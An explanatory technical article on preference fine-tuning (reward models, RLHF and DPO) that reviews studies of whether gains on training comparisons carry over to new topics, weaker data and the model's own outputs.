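# Why gains from preference fine-tuning on training comparisons may not generalise

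## What preference fine-tuning optimises, and what it is meant to achieve

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from judgements of the form "response A is better than response B". By that point the model can already continue a text and answer questions. Each judgement, called a comparison, is between two model-written responses to the same user prompt. People supply some comparisons, and other language models now supply a large share. Developers use the method for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as rules, such as tone, tact or the right amount of detail.

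The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026) places preference fine-tuning after instruction fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Preference fine-tuning is usually followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematics or coding problems and the model learns from the result. This kind of reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing budget, and some laboratories now train about ten specialist models and merge their skills into one. Laboratories still use comparisons to train models on anything a program cannot check.

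Preference datasets cover a tiny fraction of what a model could write. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used about 33,000 prompts to learn what people prefer, and Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used roughly a million pairs of responses. A response of just 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take $10^{500}$ forms, most of them gibberish. Developers also want good behaviour on prompts that nobody collected. The training objective contains no term for this wider distribution of comparisons: other prompts, other pairs of responses, and the tuned model's own outputs. Developers fit the model to the training comparisons and hope that it improves on the wider distribution too.

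### From one comparison to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the answers of many language models. A user asked for the name of the South African president. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, said this was true as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

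Only the prompt, the two texts and the verdict enter training. To turn the verdict into something a computer can optimise, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden number $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

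$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A reward difference of 0 gives even odds, a difference of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these chances. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. The PRISM comparison is evidence that the Ramaphosa answer is better than the Zuma answer, but it provides no evidence about whether either answer was good.

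A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers usually take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the weights to make the observed verdicts as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the winning response and $y_l$ for the losing one, that means minimising the logistic loss, averaged over the training comparisons:

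$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The new final layer computes a weighted sum of many internal features. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting that layer alone is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. In the PRISM pair, the preferred response is correct, but it is also longer and more cautious, so more weight on any of these features lowers the loss.

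The loss also falls when training widens the reward difference on a pair that is already ordered correctly. Suppose the difference is 1 in favour of the better response, which gives a loss of $\log(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.31. If further training widens the difference to 3, the loss drops to about 0.05, but accuracy does not change because the order was already right. Training normally widens such differences because each pair's gradient is scaled by $1-\sigma(\text{difference})$, which is still 0.27 at a difference of 1, compared with 0.5 for a tie.

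Loss can even fall while accuracy drops. If a second pair's difference falls from 0.1 to −0.1 over the same stretch of training, its loss rises from 0.64 to 0.74. The average loss over the two pairs still falls from 0.48 to 0.40, while accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

### RLHF: training the model against the score

A reward model only scores text, but a developer wants a model that writes better text. One way to get better text without changing the model's weights is best-of-N sampling, in which the developer draws N responses to a prompt, scores them all with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

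Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the weights instead. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The model as it stood before preference fine-tuning is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

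$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The left-hand expression is the average score minus a penalty. The KL divergence in the penalty measures how far the tuned model's distribution of responses has moved from the reference policy's. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the tuned model puts probability on responses that the reference policy would rarely write. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily a given divergence is penalised.

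The penalty is there because the reward model is an estimate. According to Rafailov and colleagues, it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses, and under strong optimisation true quality can decline while the score still rises.

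### DPO: the same objective without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the reward model and fits the language model to the comparisons directly. It rests on the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

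where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With a little algebra the RLHF objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The left-hand term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative, so the maximum lies at $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

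Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and what remains of the reward is

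$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\text{log-probability of } y \text{ under } \pi_\theta \;-\; \text{log-probability of } y \text{ under } \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

This is the implicit reward. It plays the part that the reward model's score plays in RLHF, and it measures how much more probable the response has become since tuning began. At the start it is zero for every response. Insert it into the logistic loss, and the DPO loss appears:

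$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

DPO and RLHF share an optimum only if the model can express every possible distribution over responses, an assumption that *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) singles out. A network with a finite number of weights cannot do this, so the two methods can settle on different policies even with unlimited clean data. DPO's implicit reward and RLHF's separate reward model can also generalise differently from the same comparisons.

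### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

When a developer reports that preference fine-tuning "worked", the claim may concern any of four things.

| Quantity | Responses it covers | Where the verdicts come from |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the training comparisons | The pairs used in training | The original annotators |
| Held-out accuracy | Unseen pairs from the same source | The same annotators, or others like them |
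| Accuracy on the wider distribution of comparisons | Other prompts, other pairs, the tuned model's own outputs | For nearly all pairs, nobody has given one |
| Quality of what the model writes | Whatever the tuned model produces | A person or model who judges it afterwards |

Accuracy in the middle two rows is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. The usual measure of written quality is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the tuned model's output to a baseline's. Training directly optimises the loss, but the developer cares about the bottom two rows. Three gaps separate the two: too few samples, a change in the kind of comparison, and the difference between ranking given responses and producing good ones.

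Training loss can fall without a matching gain in held-out accuracy when there are **too few samples**. This is overfitting, and disagreement between people makes it worse. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the great majority of datasets record either one rater's choice or only the majority's. Suppose 73% of people would prefer response A, which corresponds to a true reward difference of 1, and the dataset holds one verdict, for A. Training that widens the difference to 3 cuts the loss on that verdict from 0.31 to 0.05, but raises the expected loss on new verdicts from the same population about the same pair from 0.58 to 0.86. More comparisons of the same kind close this gap, and so does stopping training early. Lambert reports that developers usually train a reward model for only one pass over the data.

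**A change in the kind of comparison** separates held-out accuracy from accuracy on the wider distribution, and more data from the same source does little for it. The comparisons behind two open models of 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, illustrate the difficulty. According to Lambert, the preferred responses in both came from Qwen 3 32B, a mid-sized model, and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller. Held-out pairs from such a source test whether the tuned model can tell the work of a capable model from that of a weak one. A high score there is compatible with poor judgement between two competent answers, which is the choice that matters once the model is itself competent. (Both models performed well all the same. Pairs of this kind can be good for training and uninformative as a test.)

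### Fine-tuning creates comparisons that nobody has made

A developer could try to avoid a mismatch between training and use by collecting comparisons on exactly the prompts and responses that matter. In the standard procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, the responses come from the model about to be tuned. But tuning, if it works, makes the model produce responses that it seldom produced before, and annotators will have judged few or none of these. When the developer reuses a public dataset, as often happens with DPO, other models wrote the responses, so the mismatch exists from the start of tuning.

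*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that DPO and RLHF have opposite weaknesses. DPO learns from real preference judgements, but only on the two responses in each training pair, even if the model now writes different ones. RLHF trains on the model's current responses, but it relies on a reward model's estimates of which are preferred, and those estimates become less reliable as the responses move further from the training comparisons.

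He and colleagues also measured how well an implicit reward ranks the model's own new outputs. At five points in a training run, they sampled two responses to each of 1,000 unseen prompts and checked whether the implicit reward favoured the same response as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model acting as judge. The two agreed on 60.3% of pairs a fifth of the way through training and 54.6% at the end, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement must come from the task, since two samples from one model are often close in quality and a judge's choice between them is partly noise. If training makes the samples more alike, that could also explain part of the decline. But a score that ranks the model's current outputs only slightly better than chance is a poor guide to further improvement, however well it ranks the pairs in the dataset.

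### Ranking responses and writing them

A gap would remain even if a model ranked every pair correctly, because it could still write poor responses. According to Chen and colleagues, training could make a language model a strong classifier of preferences without making its text good. What the model writes depends on how it distributes probability over all possible responses, and each comparison involves only two of them.

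This can happen with DPO because its loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards, so the loss can fall while both responses become less probable. If the better response becomes half as probable as before and the worse one a twentieth as probable, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58, even though the model is now less likely to write the better response. The lost probability has gone to other responses, about which the comparison provides no information. Lambert describes this fall in both probabilities as a core issue with DPO, and adds that its exact practical effect is not well understood.

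Accuracy also depends on which ranking is counted. Held-out accuracy for DPO normally uses the implicit reward, which starts at zero for every response, so a pair counts as correct as soon as the better response has gained more log-probability than the worse one. Chen and colleagues applied a stricter test, requiring the model to give the better response the higher probability, since the model samples from its probabilities. The two measures can differ widely. If the reference policy made the worse response $e^{30}$ times as probable as the better one, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit reward difference must reach 3, and the loss must fall to 0.05, before the better response becomes the more probable one. A few dozen extra words in the better response can be enough to produce a factor of $e^{30}$, because the probability of a text shrinks with every token.

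By this stricter measure, DPO corrects very little. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small research model, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons of dialogue. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the model initially ranked in the wrong order. The loss had fallen mostly because the model widened differences on pairs already in the right order, as in the move from 1 to 3 above. Several well-known tuned models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. The measure penalises longer answers, but the figures stayed below 60% when the researchers corrected for length. These percentages are not comparable with the accuracies that developers publish for reward models.

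Chen and colleagues then tracked the win rate during DPO training, with GPT-4 as the judge. At first, the win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Once the weights had moved far enough from their starting point, the win rate fell even though ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on test data kept falling, so a developer who tracked only loss and accuracy would have missed the decline.

These were small models by present standards, but He and colleagues found a similar split in 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, using the implicit reward to measure accuracy and GPT-5.2 to judge the outputs. As DPO moved the model further from the reference policy, accuracy on held-out human comparisons kept improving, while the win rate against the reference policy peaked and then declined. They give exact figures for only one run, in which the win rate fell from 84.7% to 84.4%. That drop is well within the noise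 of a test on 1,000 prompts, so the run alone supports only the weaker conclusion that quality had stopped improving. In their RLHF runs, the learned score and the win rate rose together over the range they tested, but DPO had the higher win rate for the same small KL divergence.

Writing can also improve when accuracy does not. When He and colleagues varied the amount of training data, held-out accuracy levelled off at about half of the dataset, but the win rate kept improving well past that point.

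## How much of the gain survives a change of topic or task

The simplest way to test a tuned model beyond its training comparisons is to train it on comparisons of one kind of text, have it write another kind, and ask a judge to evaluate the results. Before *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) examined this, most studies of RLHF had tested models only on the kind of prompt they were trained on.

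Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, using about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, and then tested it on news articles. In a second task, they tested existing instruction-following models on instructions from other datasets and on requests with several dependent steps. GPT-4 judged each output against a reference answer. RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and its advantage grew as the test prompts differed more from the training prompts. However, sixteen answers to the same prompt varied much less after RLHF, and by some measures even answers to different prompts became more alike.

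That favours comparisons over imitation as a training signal, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement itself survives a change of topic or task. Kirk and colleagues reported a "generalisation gap", the win rate on familiar prompts minus the win rate on unfamiliar ones. Later work has kept using this measure, which is easy to misread.

### Five methods and three changes of domain

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, ran a larger version of the experiment on newer models. They started from Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, two open models that had been pretrained but not tuned. Each experiment has a source domain, which supplies the human comparisons, and a target domain, which supplies none. One moves from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, another from questions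 on the forum r/AskEngineers to questions on r/AskCulinary, and a third from harmful prompts about cybercrime to ones about violence and physical injury.

Besides supervised fine-tuning, they tried five preference methods: DPO, PPO, GRPO, KTO and ORPO. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and GRPO both train against a reward model. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. KTO learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. ORPO trains the model to imitate the preferred response while making the rejected one less likely, and needs no reference policy.

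For summaries and forum answers, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each output with a human-written reference. Karouzos and colleagues checked its judgments against those of volunteers on 60 pairs of answers per forum. It agreed with individual volunteers on 62% to 80% of the pairs, while the volunteers agreed with one another on 69% of the engineering pairs and 77% of the cooking pairs. The model is therefore about as reliable as another volunteer, but neither is very reliable. After correction for chance, the model's agreement with each volunteer was between 0.22 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. For summaries, where the largest effects appear, Karouzos and colleagues relied on earlier studies that had checked GPT-4 rather than GPT-5-nano.

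### Reading the generalisation gap

These are Llama's win rates on summaries, in per cent. Each model below the second row is the supervised model with further training on Reddit comparisons.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap | Reddit gain over supervised | News gain over supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | – | – |
| Supervised, on Reddit summaries | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | – | – |
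| then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | +30.30 | +22.02 |
| then KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 | +21.49 | +15.03 |
| then ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 | +1.39 | −0.77 |
| then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | −15.27 | +23.62 |
| then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | +3.00 | +22.71 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from gaps between Reddit and news win rates, such as DPO's 31.78 points, that methods trained on a fixed set of comparisons "fail to transfer" unless the developer adapts them to the target domain. But the untuned model already had a gap of 29.01 points. Supervised training and DPO together raised the win rate by 44.90 points on Reddit and 42.13 on news, so they widened the gap by less than three points. The model's summaries are also compared with the summary that came with the post on Reddit, but with a professional outlet's highlights on news, so equal win rates need not mean equal quality.

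The gain over the supervised model shows how much the comparisons contributed. DPO added 30.30 points on Reddit and 22.02 on news, which suggests that 73% of the gain carried over. That figure is somewhat too high, because raising a win rate by one point is harder near 90% than near 50%. In log-odds, the scale on which the Bradley–Terry model measures reward, the gains are about 1.80 and 0.90, so about half carried over. This conversion is rough because each win rate averages over many prompts.

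GRPO looks far better than DPO when judged by the gap between Reddit and news results, and Karouzos and colleagues credit it with preventing over-specialisation. But DPO, PPO and GRPO finish within 1.6 points of one another on news. GRPO's gap is small because it gained only 3 points on Reddit. PPO's is negative because the model got worse at Reddit summaries, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to PPO's known instability. A developer who only wants to summarise news well has little reason to prefer any of the three, and one who wants to summarise both would do better with DPO, even though it has the largest gap in the table. KTO and ORPO did worse on news than these three.

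In an extreme case, OLMo learned almost nothing from supervised training and DPO on Reddit data. Its win rates were 40.74% on Reddit and 41.70% on news, against 41.78% and 39.14% for the untuned model. The gap of −0.96 points would, on its own, suggest perfect transfer. When Karouzos and colleagues included news summaries in the supervised stage and then ran DPO on the same Reddit comparisons, OLMo reached 87.78% on Reddit and 66.90% on news. The gap grew to 20.88 points, even though both win rates were at least 25 points higher than before.

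### Forum answers: small gaps and little to transfer

On forum questions nearly all the gaps are within a few points of zero, and many are negative. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that judges favour a clear, direct answer in any domain, while a news summary follows conventions that a model does not learn from Reddit posts, such as a formal tone and a dense opening. The two forums also share a format and have questions of similar length, whereas the news articles are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts. The untuned Llama fits this account, as it scored 6.78 points higher on cooking than on engineering. OLMo fits it less well, because its untuned gap on summaries was only 2.64 points. The size of the gap therefore depends on the base model as well as the task.

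A small gap here does not mean that a gain carried over. Training the untuned Llama directly with DPO on engineering comparisons raised its win rate by 9.42 points on engineering questions but only 0.59 on cooking questions. KTO raised it by 9.63 and 0.16 points. DPO's gap was only 2.05 points, even though its cooking answers had hardly improved. When supervised training came first, DPO added nothing on engineering either, so there was no gain to carry over.

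The judge may also overlook a loss of quality. One cook asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The Llama model tuned on engineering comparisons explained that the vegetables soak up fat, stop the pan from smoking and reduce the risk of an oven fire, but it hardly mentioned flavour or gravy. Karouzos and colleagues therefore wrote a second prompt instructing the judge to expect a professional cook's manner and kitchen vocabulary. The DPO model's win rate on cooking questions fell from 61.45% to 57.62%, and they infer that the original judge had missed a real mismatch. Some of that drop probably comes from the new prompt, because a model trained to imitate answers from the cooking forum, with no engineering comparisons, fell nearly as much, from 64.94% to 61.45%.

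In the safety experiment, an automatic moderation service from OpenAI replaced the judge, and the score is the share of responses it did not flag. The untuned Llama scored 38.40% on cybercrime and 32.90% on violence. GRPO with a reward model fitted to cybercrime comparisons raised these to 43.90% and 39.50%, so the small gain carried over in full. OLMo's gains were larger. KTO, applied directly, raised its score by 38.58 points on cybercrime and 28.27 on violence, while DPO raised it by only 19.26 and 9.90. The method therefore affected both the size of the gain and the share that transferred, but KTO did better here, whereas DPO did better on the summaries.

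### What a teacher model's answers add

Collecting human comparisons in every new domain is expensive, so Karouzos and colleagues tried pseudo-labelling instead. They used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to generate three responses to each target prompt, then labelled each of these as preferred and the human-written original as rejected. Nobody judged the pairs individually, but in a check on 200 of them, GPT-5-nano chose the larger model's response 96.5% of the time on news and 97.5% on cooking.

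This worked better than anything else they tried. Supervised training on the teacher's news summaries took Llama to 83.37% on news, and a tenth of the teacher's data gave a similar result, 83.68%. The best result without a teacher was 68.50%, from DPO on Reddit comparisons after supervised training on both domains. The same training with a teacher gave 76.04% on cooking questions. In the safety tests, nearly every method trained this way scored above 95% on violence with Llama.

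The comparisons contributed little to this success. Imitating the teacher's answers gave 83.37% on news, and adding preference training on the teacher–human pairs lowered this to 83.01% with KTO, 82.38% with ORPO and 78.50% with DPO. The drop was much larger on OLMo, where a round of DPO on pseudo-labelled pairs cut the safety scores achieved by imitation from 99.78% to 74.52% on cybercrime and from 95.64% to 63.14% on violence.

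To test whether the gain came from the teacher or from the news articles, Karouzos and colleagues had the same teacher write summaries of Reddit posts and trained on those instead. DPO's win rate on news was 58.09% with the original human comparisons, 62.88% with the teacher's Reddit summaries, and 78.50% with the teacher's news summaries. Of the 20.4-point gain, about 4.8 points came from having a better writer and about 15.6 from having the right subject.

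The win rates probably overstate the benefit. At test time the model's summary is compared with a human reference, and the training pairs used the same kind of reference as the rejected summary. A judge that prefers the teacher's style 96.5% of the time will also prefer a student that has copied that style.

The students copied it closely. The researchers sampled sixteen summaries of each of 500 articles and measured how much their meanings varied, as one minus the average similarity between numerical representations of the texts. Supervised training on Reddit data scored 0.46 and DPO on Reddit comparisons 0.24. After pseudo-labelling, supervised training, DPO, KTO and ORPO all scored 0.07 or 0.08. PPO and GRPO kept more variety, at 0.22 and 0.25, but PPO had been the least varied method when trained on Reddit data alone, so reinforcement learning does not reliably protect diversity.

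Summaries of articles on food fads, a Greek island and football refereeing all began "The article discusses", followed by what the author describes or advises. Karouzos and colleagues found this pattern in about 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries, close to the teacher's 10.5%, and in about 0.2% of the human ones. Each summary is fluent, and a judge that reads them one at a time cannot detect that they all sound the same. This sameness may be acceptable in a tool that summarises office documents, but it is not acceptable for fiction or brainstorming.

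### Weak comparisons that improve a stronger model

Training comparisons can differ from use in quality as well as topic, since the compared responses can be worse than what the model already writes. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training on such responses can still help a good deal. They hypothesise that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when both are worse than its own.

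They took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed every response from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Training it to imitate the preferred responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Using DPO on the same responses, each paired with a rejected one, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

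The gain was larger in a bigger test. Geng and colleagues started with the supervised 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, which averaged 57.2 over eleven benchmarks. They had Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B answer the 271,000 prompts in Tülu 3's preference dataset, and always marked the 3B model's answer as preferred, without checking individual pairs. DPO on these comparisons raised the average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 comparisons, which drew on 70B models and GPT-4o's verdicts.

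On individual benchmarks, the student outscored the models that supplied its training responses. With comparisons that preferred Llama 3.2 3B to its 1B sibling, the student's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76.0% to 81.5%, although the 3B model itself scored 75.7%. These benchmarks mostly check answers rather than ask a judge about style, so they are more convincing evidence of transfer than a win rate would be. However, the gains were uneven. In the best run, the score on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges open-ended answers, rose from 12.2 to 36.1, while the score on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, rose only from 69.2 to 69.4.

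Geng and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in a toy experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. They trained it on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two. Training the model to imitate the preferred responses lowered the average to 4.4, while DPO raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. When the preference was reversed, DPO lowered the average to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, the average stayed at 6.1. The model had learned from DPO to write more headings rather than to write three, and it went far beyond any example. The same kind of extrapolation lifts mathematics scores above the teacher's, but it can also turn a mild stylistic preference into nonsense.

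For a simplified case they could prove why the direction can be right. Take a classifier whose accuracy depends only on the angle between its weight vector and the true one, $\theta^*$. Train a student to prefer the labels of a teacher $\theta_c$ to those of a worse teacher $\theta_r$. On average each step moves the student along

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

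If $\theta^*$ has unit length, the component of $v$ along it is $\cos(\theta_c,\theta^*) - \cos(\theta_r,\theta^*)$, which is positive whenever the preferred teacher is more accurate, however bad both are. The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' mistakes. It does harm mainly where it reinforces the student's own mistakes, and this effect is usually small in high dimensions because randomly placed errors are nearly perpendicular to each other. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of such teacher pairs will help the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

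The benefit can be small, though. If all the errors are exactly perpendicular, their update rule raises the student's accuracy in this example to at most about 80.2%. Training indefinitely would then turn its weights towards $v$ and reduce accuracy to about 57%, below both teachers. The proof shows that weak comparisons can move a student in the right direction, but it does not explain gains as large as those with Tülu, and real language models may well share mistakes that the proof treats as independent.

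Geng and colleagues also found that training the Tülu student to prefer answers from Qwen's 72B model over those from its 32B or 14B model made the student worse. Both responses in each pair became less probable during this training, and the researchers suspect that the student was unlearning good answers, since even the rejected ones were much better than its own.

### When the gain carries over

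Supervised training before the comparisons made a large difference to transfer in the summary experiments. When Llama first imitated summaries of both Reddit posts and news, DPO on Reddit comparisons added 26.16 points on Reddit and 11.19 on news. When it first imitated only news summaries, the same DPO training added less than 2 points on either. Karouzos and colleagues then added a round of imitation on Reddit summaries between the news stage and DPO, and the final news win rate rose from 56.82% to 65.56%. Llama seems to have needed practice with news summaries to be able to write them, and with Reddit summaries to learn much from comparing them. This is not a general rule, since OLMo did well after imitating news summaries alone.

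For the gain to carry over, the features that separate preferred from rejected responses must also be useful in the new setting. In the Tülu experiment, a more capable model wrote the preferred answers to many kinds of prompts, so these features had a fair chance of being useful on any benchmark. Engineering answers that readers liked may differ from the others partly in technical rigour, which is less useful in answers about cooking.

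A theoretical result also depends on which features vary in the training data. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and proves a bound on the tuned policy's generalisation error. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the amount of training data, so four times the data halves it. The proof requires "feature coverage", which roughly means that the data vary enough in the features that determine the reward. If Reddit comparisons never contrast a formal summary with a chatty one, collecting more of them will not teach the model which to prefer on news.

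Weak supervision can fail across datasets too. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that strong reward models trained on preference labels from weaker models looked successful on the source dataset but failed to transfer to others, apparently because fine-tuning had pulled them towards features particular to the source. This is compatible with the Tülu result, because Geng and colleagues measured a tuned model's benchmark performance after training on a broad mixture of prompts, and a model can get better at mathematics without learning to predict the preferences of another dataset's annotators.

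## What a limited set of comparisons leaves undetermined

A reward model gives every response a score, and a tuned language model gives every response a probability, including responses that the training comparisons don't cover. The comparisons determine only some of these numbers, and the rest depend on the network's architecture, its pretraining and chance.

### Rewards are fixed only along chains of comparisons

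Suppose annotators judge four responses to one prompt, but only ever compare A with B and C with D. A beats B 73% of the time and C beats D equally often, so the Bradley–Terry model puts both reward differences at 1. Rewards of (1, 0, 1, 0) for A, B, C and D fit these results perfectly, and so do (1, 0, 6, 5), but A's chance of beating D is 73% under the first set and less than 2% under the second. More verdicts on the same two pairs, however many, would make the estimates of the two differences more precise but would not determine how A compares with D.

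The ambiguity disappears if annotators also compare B with C. If they split evenly, the rewards must be (1, 0, 0, −1), up to a constant, and A should beat D 88% of the time even though nobody has compared the two. More generally, the comparisons form a graph in which each response is a point and a line joins any two responses that someone has compared. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the comparisons determine the rewards up to one shared constant if a path connects every two points. If the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece has its own free constant.

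The training loss has the same blind spot. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the average logistic loss equals

$$\text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{true chance that } y \text{ beats } y' \,\big\|\, \sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

where the average counts each pair as often as it occurs in the data. A pair that never occurs has zero weight, so the model's prediction for it can be anything at all without changing the loss.

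In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out that preference datasets for language models typically have only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses. Each response appears once, so no two comparisons share a response. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of whole models, which at the time had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. Estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons.

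The lack of comparisons between responses to different prompts does little harm to tuning itself, since RLHF and DPO only compare responses to the same prompt. It matters when a developer treats the reward scores as absolute. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code, which provides no basis for saying that a poem is better than a program. A more serious gap is that annotators compared only two responses to each prompt, which leaves undetermined how those two rank against the others that the tuned model might write.

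Even the size of the difference between two compared responses can be undetermined. If A has won its only comparison, raising A's reward always makes that result more probable, so the best-fitting reward is infinite. According to a 1957 condition cited by Fang and colleagues, the best-fitting rewards are finite only if, however the responses are split into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. A dataset in which each response appears in only one comparison cannot meet this condition. Regularisation or early stopping keeps the rewards finite, but the size of a learned difference then depends partly on the training settings.

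### How a network fills the gaps

Reward modelling can work because a network computes rewards from features that many responses share, rather than storing a separate reward for each response. A judgement about one pair therefore affects the network's predictions about other pairs.

An example adapted from *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows how preference tuning can generalise correctly. Three responses have two features each, with values (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and comparisons establish that the second response is better than the first by 1. Then the second feature's weight must exceed the first's by 2, so the third response must be better than the second by 1, even though it was never compared. A model tuned on this reward should make both compared responses less probable and the third more probable.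 DPO often lowers the probabilities of both compared responses, and this can therefore be a sign of correct generalisation.

Song and colleagues simulated preference fine-tuning with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. The best response was among the other 50. DPO and reinforcement learning both raised its probability, while the preferred responses in the data became less probable. In a second simulation, each of 500 responses had its own parameter, and the comparisons covered only half of them. DPO still moved probability to the other half, but the comparisons gave no information about which of those responses were good.

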